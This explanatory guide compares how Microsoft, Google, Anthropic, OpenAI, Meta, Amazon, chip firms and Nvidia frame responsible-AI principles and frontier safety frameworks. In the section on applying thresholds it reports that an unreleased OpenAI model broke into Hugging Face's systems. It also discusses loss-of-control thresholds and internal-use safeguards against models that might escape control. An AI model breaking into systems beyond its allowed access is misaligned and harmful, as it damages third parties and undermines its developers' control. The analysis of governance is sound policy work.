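Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard shows how a company can make someone responsible for that choice. In version 2, which Microsoft (2022) published, most principles have several goals and most goals have numbered requirements. Fairness has three goals. The first is about whether a product works equally well for different groups, and the second is about stereotypes and demeaning output. The third, F2, covers AI that helps decide who gets loans, jobs, housing, medical care and similar things. It requires teams to minimize differences in the rates at which groups receive them. In the loan example, that favors the second version, although a team may record "justifiable factors" for any remaining difference.

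A guide for product teams, also from Microsoft (2022), works through an invented example: a system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay so that a hospital can assign beds. With the Standard's requirements filled in, the process runs like this:

1. The team lists who could be harmed. Patients on low incomes may have gone home early in the past because they could not afford to stay. A model that learns from their records may predict short stays for such patients and make it harder for them to get a bed.
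2. The team matches the harm to goal F2 and plans to compare the system's predictions for these patients with those for others.
3. Before testing, it writes down the largest difference between groups that it will accept.
4. It completes an impact assessment, a form that describes the system, its uses and its possible harms and names the people who will review it. They must give their approval before development starts.
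5. Because the system affects access to healthcare, it counts as a "Sensitive Use". The team has to report it to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which sits outside the product team and can add requirements.
6. The team tests the system, tries to reduce any differences, records the results before release and tells customers about the differences that remain.
7. It reviews the form at least once a year and before each new stage of release.

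Microsoft's assessment template (2022) ends with a table for each reviewer's name and role, the date and any comments. If a hospital's AI system later sends poor patients home too early, Microsoft can find out who approved the assessment and what they knew. The template therefore provides much more accountability than a statement about treating all people fairly.

The process has weak points, though. The product team sets its own limit on the difference between groups, and the fairness goals do not forbid release if the system exceeds it. The team then has to reconsider the design, document the remaining difference and inform customers. At minimum, a product manager checks that the form is complete. Any further approvals depend on the team's part of the company. Everyone who signs works for Microsoft, so the hospital has to rely on what Microsoft chooses to tell it.

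Microsoft has since replaced the 2022 version of its Standard, so a buyer should ask for the current requirements before relying on any clause in the old one. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a new Standard with one chapter on AI that Microsoft develops and another on AI applications from other companies that it deploys. Some requirements apply to every system, and others only to particular situations, such as frontier models or AI agents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says the company wanted rules it could update as capabilities and risks change. That is sensible for engineers but harder for outsiders, who need to know which version was in force when a product came out.

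Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings, and the program's leaders regularly report to a board committee. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Use cases were systems built for particular customers. These figures show that staff use the process, but an investor would learn more from the number of reviews that ended in a redesign or a refusal.

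You can compare companies' principles by checking whether each set includes a duty, a test, a named reviewer and a consequence for failing. Google, for instance, describes a four-phase process for responsible AI development, and its latest annual progress report covers several layers of oversight, according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*. You would then need to find out who in those layers can stop a launch.

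### The World Benchmarking Alliance's test

Few readers have time to follow every company's principles down to a form. The World Benchmarking Alliance offers a shortcut with seven yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the company commit to its own principles?
2. Has it established principles of its own?
3. Are they in a standalone document?
4. Do they include human rights?
5. Does a committee oversee ethical AI?
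6. Does the company describe how it puts ethical AI into practice?
7. Does it carry out human rights impact assessments of its AI?

In 2024, the seven companies came out as follows.

| Company | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
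| Samsung | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| IBM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| Apple | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Amazon | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |

Amazon's score looks strange for a company with eight headings on its list, but the list's purpose probably explains it. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* presents the headings as "dimensions" that help people who develop AI systems on its cloud weigh benefits and risks and organize their decisions. This is advice on designing a system well, and it contains no promise about what Amazon itself will build or whom it will sell to.

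The test is good at identifying companies that have no committee, account of their practice or impact assessments to show that they follow their principles. Question 7 is the hardest, and only Microsoft passed it among these seven companies. Microsoft commissioned human rights assessments of its AI in 2018 and of generative AI in 2024.

But a "yes" means only that something exists, and none of the seven questions is about what a company refuses to do. The Chinese search company Baidu scored seven out of seven, as Microsoft did, but that doesn't mean the two would turn down the same customers. Alphabet's six points are for the principles it had in 2024, which included a list of uses it would not pursue. Google deleted that list a few months later, and Alphabet might still have scored six without it.

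### Google's list of excluded uses

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract. That June it published its AI principles, with four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, although where there was a material risk of harm Google could go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
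- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help others do so;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google also said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The list therefore did not ban all military work, and people disagreed about what it covered. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Some employees protested that the technology could help the Israeli military and its surveillance. Google replied that the contract was not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. Both sides could use the list to support their arguments,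 but it did not settle the dispute.

Google removed it on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the new principles in a post that Common Dreams (2025), a progressive news site, reproduced in part. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

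There is a reasonable case for the change. By 2025 several of Google's rivals were already working with defense agencies. A flat rule against weapons also excludes systems many people would want a democracy to have, such as one that shoots down drones heading for a city. If Google refuses the work, a less careful company may do it.

Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning limits it had set for itself just when responsible leadership mattered most. It said this showed why voluntary principles cannot replace law. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, told Bloomberg that Google would probably now work directly on technology that can kill people.

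Google's reasons fit the weapons rule better than the surveillance rule. Competition with authoritarian states may be a reason to help a democracy defend itself, but it is much harder to see why a democracy would need surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, the only kind the old rule excluded. Google could have rewritten the weapons rule and kept the others.

Google has kept the weighing of benefits against risks that was part of the first item in 2018, and now promises to develop and deploy AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". International law and human rights also remain in the text. In 2018 Google used them to define work it would refuse, but it now lists them among the things that its oversight and due diligence should take into account.

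### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A year later, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested the limits another company had set on the use of its AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions in its contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. Customers could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans".

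In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

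The Pentagon argued that the law should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. The argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. Amodei replied that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a human. He also argued that the law has not caught up with AI. An agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. On that view, a promise to stay within the law would not rule out the surveillance that the prohibition was meant to prevent.

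Two courts then reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may decide that Anthropic's restrictions make Claude the wrong product and buy another, but it may not punish the company for refusing by telling other agencies to cut ties or by barring military contractors from unrelated business with it.

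On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude, in a case brought under a 2018 procurement security law. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the systems of the department or its contractors was a national security risk. The third dissented. Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Together, the two rulings seem to let the Pentagon shut Claude out of its own supply chain but not extend the punishment to the rest of Anthropic's business. In practice, the rest of the business may still be affected. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

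OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day and a half of Anthropic's refusal. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement reflected the same two concerns about domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI's released wording allowed use for all lawful purposes, and it ruled out AI control of autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

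Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defense work. Then, in May, the Pentagon announced agreements with companies including these three and OpenAI to use their AI on its classified networks for lawful operational use, the kind of terms that Anthropic had rejected.

### A prohibition or a balance

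If a government agency wants software to identify everyone at a protest from street cameras and record who attended, a company could respond in at least three ways, depending on what it has promised.

If a company explicitly prohibits a use, such as mass surveillance, the argument is about whether a particular system fits that description. People can disagree about that, but outsiders can produce evidence that helps. Journalists described what an Israeli defense unit was doing, and Microsoft checked and disabled services for the unit in September 2025. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, cited the company's rule against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

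If a company has agreed to let an agency use its technology for any lawful purpose, the permitted uses depend on the law where the agency operates. A legislature or court can change that limit without the company's consent, and so can a defense department if the limit refers to the department's own policy.

If the company has promised to weigh benefits against risks, as Google has, the answer depends on how it weighs them. In favor of building the system, it might count the crimes the agency could solve, the value of the contract to its research and the chance that a rival would build the system anyway. It would have to weigh these against the people who will stay at home next time because they are afraid of the cameras. No formula compares these things, and Google does not promise to publish its reasoning. Whether it built the system or refused, a critic could not show that it had broken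 its principles.

Weighing has the advantage that it can deal with uses nobody foresaw when the company wrote its rules. A prohibition covers only what it names. For example, Anthropic's surveillance clause protects only Americans, and its weapons clause does not stop a soldier from using Claude to help choose a target. The best set of principles would firmly prohibit a few uses and require the company to weigh all others and record the result. Google's 2018 text came close to this.

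A company's page of principles often omits its prohibitions, so a comparison needs other sources too. In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system, and Microsoft said it would not sell such technology to US police until there was a national law. Those limits appeared in a letter to Congress and in public statements, and none is in the headings in the table above. Limits on use also appear in terms of service and contracts, as Anthropic's did. For each limit, it helps to note whom it protects, which products it covers and whether the company can drop it without telling anyone.

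## How to compare policies on dangerous model capabilities

A company can use a ban on mass surveillance to decide which customers to turn away, but such a ban is little help when the model's capabilities are themselves dangerous. A model that can help someone build a weapon can help any customer do so, including those the company knows nothing about. Developers address this problem in their safety frameworks.

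### How a safety framework works

The frameworks differ in detail but follow roughly the same six steps.

1. Choose the dangers. A developer picks a few kinds of severe harm, since it cannot test for everything. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a danger only if there is a plausible path to it, tests can measure it, people could not cause it with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair. On these criteria it dropped persuasion from the framework. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

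2. Set thresholds. The developer describes in advance an ability that would call for action. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company works backwards: it looks for the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities the model would need.

3. Test the model. Nobody can find out whether a model would help a terrorist by giving it to one, so developers use substitutes such as exam questions, planning tasks and trials with volunteers. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound, since users often get more out of a model after its release. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which should go off before a model reaches the real one.

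4. Add safeguards. Refusals, monitoring and identity checks limit what users can get from the model. Security measures protect the weights, because anyone who steals them can strip out the refusals.

5. Decide on release. Someone at the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At its most serious thresholds, Google requires a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to release in a particular way.

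6. Report. The developer publishes some of its results, usually when it releases the model, and leaves out details that could help attackers or competitors.

When a model reaches a threshold, the company usually has to add safeguards before going ahead, but it rarely has to shelve the model.

### Which version is in force

Developers revise their frameworks so often that a quotation needs a date. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, and the first made the biggest changes. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It fears that if it paused alone, the least careful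 developers would set the pace.

In return, Anthropic added a roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report, published every three to six months, on the dangers of its models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomes both for their transparency but points out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow in practice, though it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The honesty is a gain, but anyone who relied on Anthropic to halt development regardless of its rivals has lost that assurance. METR's December 2025 count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development still includes Anthropic's old text.

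Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. It added "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe, and raised the security it recommends for models that could help attackers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, calls the update an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph and names no committee or officer.

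OpenAI has two frameworks. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it adds manipulation and loss of control to the list of dangers. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026). In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

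Meta replaced its framework in April 2026 with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) describes as significantly updated and more rigorous. Meta's promise to stop development at its "critical" threshold comes from the 2025 text, so readers would need to check the new one before quoting that promise as current policy. The Microsoft and Amazon frameworks that METR compared also date from 2025. Microsoft's new Responsible AI Standard also has requirements for frontier models, so its framework may not be the only text that governs a release.

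### Six frameworks side by side

The columns for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta describe their 2025 frameworks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Question | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.1, April 2026 | 2025 | 2025 | 2025; Meta replaced it in April 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; OpenAI is rewriting it |
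| Which dangers? | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and loss of human control | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, including AI research | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
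| How does it word thresholds? | Mostly by the extra harm to expect from a model's help | Four levels, from low to critical, by how much the model helps and whom | By abilities that could cause severe public harm | By whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | By what people could do with the model, or what it could do itself | "High" increases existing risks; "Critical" creates a new kind of threat |
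| What must happen at a threshold? | Safeguards, a security check and, at critical levels, a safety case | Reduce the risk to medium or low before release | Apply "appropriate safeguards" | High: reduce the risk before release. Critical: stop | Keep up set protections or carry out planned ones; analyze the risk in public | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
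| Must development stop, or only release? | Release waits for safeguards; development can continue if security is adequate | Both, if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough | Only release | High: only release. Critical: both | Neither automatically, apart from clauses that depend on rivals | High: only release. Critical: development, until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Who decides? | The "appropriate governance function" | Executive officers or their delegates | Senior leaders | Senior leaders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them |
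| Who outside reviews? | Experts, "as needed" | Experts, where appropriate | Experts may help with tests | Experts, where appropriate | At least one reviewer for heavily redacted reports on its most capable models; a yearly check of procedure | Testers and experts, when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |
| What does the company publish? | No fixed public report; it aims to tell governments about serious risks it has not reduced | Capabilities, limits and risk level | Safety test information at launch | A safety report on its Muse Spark model, April 2026 | Risk Reports, with redactions | Test results and reasons for major releases, possibly redacted |

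At all six companies, executives or people they appoint decide whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic specifies which executives decide, so a journalist knows whom to ask. It also requires them to send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. At Google, a journalist would first have to find out which "governance function" was the appropriate one.

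Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are also the most detailed. A reviewer, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and publishes a commentary on it. But Anthropic is only required to arrange a review if a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic decides on its own whether a model has crossed the threshold, and decides with the trust whether the missing information is important. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

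Google is willing to keep training a model that could help someone build a weapon because it sees the danger as coming from outsiders who use or steal the model. Keeping the model private guards against outside use, and securing the weights guards against theft. Google assumes that background checks and access restrictions are enough to stop its own staff from misusing the model. When a model might escape human control, Google also requires safeguards on risky internal uses, since such a model could do damage without leaving the company.

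Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although all five other companies have one. As a result, no level of hacking ability would by itself cross a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic writes that the policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that it handles other risks elsewhere, so it may still address hacking outside the policy.

### A biological weapon and a novice

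Suppose a developer has trained but not yet released a model, and tests with its refusals switched off suggest that it would give someone with a basic science education serious help towards a known biological weapon. None of the six texts would force the company to stop training because of this finding alone, as long as it believed it could control the risk, but they differ on almost everything else.

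OpenAI's "High" threshold fits the case most closely. A model reaches this threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's internal safety group would review the test results and recommend safeguards. The company would need strong security for the model's weights during development and protection against misuse before release. Its legal framework has the same threshold, called Tier 2, and rules out release while the remaining risk is unacceptable.

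OpenAI would still have to judge whether the help was "meaningful" and whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because a team that was 70% confident in its safeguards and one that was 99% confident could both claim to have followed the text.

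Anthropic asks whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such a weapon and also to deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophe. If so, the company must maintain or improve its existing protections, which would then cover the new model. These include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), rewards for people who find ways past them, and controls against theft. Anthropic can change the details if the protections stay at least as strong, and it would have to judge whether they do.

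Google's critical threshold depends on the "additional expected harm at severe scale" that people with low to medium resources could cause with the model's help, so a finding about one novice is not enough to apply it. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by its size. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The additional expected harm would be 2 in 10,000 times 100,000, or 20 deaths a year. Because Google's framework doesn't define "severe" with a figure, one analyst could call this harm severe based on the size of the attack, while another could disagree because the expected increase is 20 deaths a year.

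At the critical level, Google would need a safety case before release. At the lower, tracked level, it would have to assess the remaining risk but would not need a safety case. At either level, it could take into account that other public models offered similar help with weaker safeguards, which would make its own release look less dangerous.

Microsoft would have to decide whether the novices in the tests were "medium-skilled" or "low-skilled". In the wording METR collected, a model reaches the high level if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science or engineering education, and the critical level if it significantly lowers barriers for a low-skilled person. Someone with a basic science education could count as either. At both levels, Microsoft would have to reduce the risk to medium or low before release, and its executives would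 have to find that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. If it could not reduce the risk enough, it would pause development and release.

Amazon's threshold is harder to reach in this example. The model would have to enable a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, with help that goes materially beyond other public research and tools. "Serious help towards" a weapon could fall well short of that, and Amazon could then release the model without the safeguards its framework requires at the threshold. If the model crossed the threshold, Amazon would have to hold back the release until it had put in place safeguards that its senior leaders considered appropriate.

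Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model's risk level depended on whether it would "uniquely enable" one of several scenarios, including one in which small groups with little or moderate skill carry out complex biological work. A model that would do so was critical risk, and Meta would stop development if it could not reduce the risk. A model that gave significant help but did not uniquely enable a scenario was high risk, and Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk to moderate. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could argue that a model was not critical if someone could have done the same work with another tool.

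### Why the thresholds do not form a ranking

Ranking the companies on this example, with OpenAI near the cautious end and Amazon near the other, would not mean much because they measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Amazon with whatever else is public. Anthropic has no baseline year for help to novices, but for novel weapons it compares a model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

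If a competitor has already published a model that gives novices serious help, an equally capable model from Amazon would add little to what is public and may stay below Amazon's threshold. The same model would still cross OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI compares models with what was available in 2021, when nobody had such a tool. Amazon's approach has some logic, because holding back a model does little good if everyone can download an equally capable one. But if every company reasons that way, ten models in a row could each add a little to the one before without any crossing a threshold, even though the tenth was far more dangerous than anything available at the start.

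The tests differ as well. One company might give 50 volunteers a model and another 50 only a search engine, ask both groups to plan a harmless laboratory task, and find that 20 people in the first group succeed and 10 in the second. Another company might report that its model answered 85% of a set of expert questions correctly. These results can't be converted into each other, and none of the six companies sets a number in its biological threshold for how much help is too much. Companies also handle doubt differently. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, so it may report a crossing earlier than a company that waits for positive evidence, even if the two models are equally dangerous.

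Policies also differ in how they account for safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do before the company adds protections. Meta's 2025 framework required the company to stop development only if a model was critical and Meta could not reduce the risk, so Meta could continue if it was confident in its own safeguards. The word "critical" is also misleading because companies use it differently. OpenAI uses it for threats without precedent, a level above "High". Google's "critical capability level" for biological weapons is much closer to OpenAI's "High", and Amazon calls all of its thresholds critical. Readers therefore learn very little from a headline that calls one company's model critical and another's high unless they look up both definitions.

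A more useful comparison starts from a test result and looks at what each company compared the model with, who ran the test, whether the model's refusals were switched off, and what the company did differently afterwards.

### How companies apply their thresholds

OpenAI applied its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding and reported that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

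At that level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also stopped many Astra jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, but continued some training and testing that met the new security requirements. The threshold was only part of the reason. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

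In practice, "halt further development" meant a partial halt. The wording allows this because OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough for work to resume. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but the update was still under way in August 2026.

A forecast can be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. With such AI, a company's technology could advance faster than its safety work. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

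Progress has doubled here when a developer makes two normal years' gains in effective computing power in one year. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient. Its effective computing power then grows 9-fold in one normal year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two, so progress has doubled if it grows 81-fold in one year. Anthropic compares the new pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

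Because the policy says "observe or expect", Anthropic can treat the threshold as met before it has measured a doubling.

Acting on a forecast makes sense because a company that waits for proof may have little time left to prepare if AI research begins to accelerate itself. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a test result. Anthropic is also allowed to redact trade secrets and details of its training methods from its public Risk Reports, and these could include some of the evidence for a forecast. Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define. It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it clarified that faster research with AI does not count if overall progress is steady or slowing.

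An expected doubling would not cross the comparable thresholds at Google or OpenAI. Google's first threshold for AI research requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate development and that progress has sped up substantially as a result, so a forecast would not be enough. A doubling would fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

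OpenAI would have to halt development at its threshold, but crossing Anthropic's threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic's policy links the threshold to plans for better security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports. The outside review rule applies to reports that cover a model that has crossed the threshold. If a finding that the threshold had been crossed rested only on expected progress, it would be unclear whether any existing model counted, and so whether a heavily redacted report needed outside review.

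## How to judge what chip companies promise

None of the six safety frameworks above governs the sale of a chip. Chip companies publish AI commitments of their own, but it is easy to mistake a promise about office software for one about the processors that OpenAI trains its models on. Before weighing the words, work out which of four roles the company is making the promise in:

- as a user of AI in its own offices and factories;
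- as a maker of products that run AI, such as phone chips;
- as a model developer;
- as a supplier of the computing power that other companies train on.

A chip company's influence over the most dangerous models comes almost entirely from supplying computing power, and it usually promises least about that.

### TSMC as a user of AI

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, issued the company's *Responsible AI Policy* in July 2026. It contains the principles that TSMC follows "when using AI", so it covers the company's own use of AI but not the many AI chips it makes.

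At TSMC, four bodies share oversight of AI: the board of directors, the Audit & Risk Committee, a Risk Management Steering Committee and an AI Center of Excellence. The center, staffed from different parts of the company, writes the rules and procedures. TSMC does not explain which of the four can refuse a system that a factory manager wants.

TSMC firmly rules out deploying AI that deliberately manipulates people, exploits their vulnerabilities or gives them social scores. It also rules out using biometric data, such as face scans, for unauthorized tracking or to infer sensitive facts about people. The European Union's AI Act bans very similar practices. The word "unauthorized" leaves a gap, though, because TSMC doesn't explain whose authorization would count.

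Suppose TSMC wants to use a tool that ranks job applicants. It must first decide who is responsible for the tool's output and assess the harm the tool could do. If hiring counts as a "critical decision", a person must always be able to step in. TSMC must also limit the personal data the tool uses and give its recruiters enough information to use it safely. The promise on bias is weaker because TSMC only "strives to avoid" it. TSMC also does not promise to publish its assessments, so an applicant who suspected unfair treatment could not count on having one to consult.

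This is a decent policy for a company that mostly uses AI to run factories, but it doesn't cover customers. TSMC could follow every line of it and still manufacture processors for someone else's social scoring system. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024 over US export rules, and a policy like this one would not have required it to stop.

### Qualcomm, Arm, Intel and AMD as makers of products

Qualcomm designs processors that run AI models directly on phones, laptops and cars. Its six AI principles cover privacy and security, robustness and safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, and environmental sustainability. Each begins with "We believe", as in "We believe responsible AI systems should be safe and reliable". That is nearly a definition of a responsible system, so Qualcomm could sincerely believe it and still sell chips for unreliable systems.

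At Qualcomm, a group of engineers, lawyers and other specialists follows the company's AI activities and changes in AI law and technical standards, and "strives to align" the company's practices with those changes. Qualcomm does not name anyone who must approve a product, whereas Microsoft's assessment form has a line for each reviewer.

The most practical item on Qualcomm's page is its work with Truepic, an image verification company. They are working on ways to record where a photo or video came from and whether AI has altered it. A phone's processor handles a picture before any app can edit it, so a chip designer is well placed to help. In June 2025 Qualcomm also signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, another statement of values, which the Vatican launched in 2020. Signing it doesn't require Qualcomm's chips to pass any test.

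Arm is further from the finished product than Qualcomm because it licenses processor designs to other companies, which build them into their own chips. In its 2019 AI Trust Manifesto, Arm wrote that human safety must come first in the design of any AI system and that users have a right to know who is responsible for its decisions. Arm can apply these principles to its own designs and software, but a phone maker does not commit to them by using an Arm design.

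Intel's principles for responsible AI include human rights, human oversight, privacy and protection of the environment. Internal councils review its AI projects during development, a procedure that Qualcomm's page lacks. Intel also makes a promise about customers in its human rights policy, discussed below.

AMD mentions AI in two places on its corporate responsibility page. It lists "AI Innovation" among its public policy priorities, and it uses the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, in designing its cybersecurity program. That program protects AMD's own networks and has no bearing on how anyone uses an AMD processor. The page sets out no AI principles, so a buyer who needs a commitment on the use of AMD's processors should ask the company for the policy that covers the particular product.

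### Nvidia as a model developer

Nvidia also trains models, including the Nemotron family, whose weights it publishes. Its safety framework is one of the twelve in METR's collection. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that took effect in August 2025 and works quite differently from OpenAI's or Google's.

A product team first gives a model three scores from 1 to 5: one for its intended use, one for what it can do and one for how independently it acts. The highest of the three becomes the model's risk level. A model that recognizes objects would score 1 if a shop used it to count stock. If a hospital used the same model to identify surgical instruments, it would score 3, because mistakes could injure a patient. Nvidia ties oversight to the level, with examples like these:

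| Level | Examples that put a model at this level | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail; object detection | Engineers record test results |
| 2 | Finance or education; text generation | Engineers record test results |
| 3 | Healthcare or politics; molecule discovery | Engineers also record safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| 4 | Defense; biometric identification; an autonomous agent under human oversight | A business unit leader approves a detailed assessment |
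| 5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities; an agent that acts without the user's approval | An independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, approves a detailed assessment |

The detailed assessment gives each hazard a number from 1 to 64. Nvidia multiplies three factors:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4. Each of the other four items gets 0.5, 1 or 2 points, with more points for harm that lasts longer, arrives faster, or is harder to detect or predict. The largest possible score is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64.

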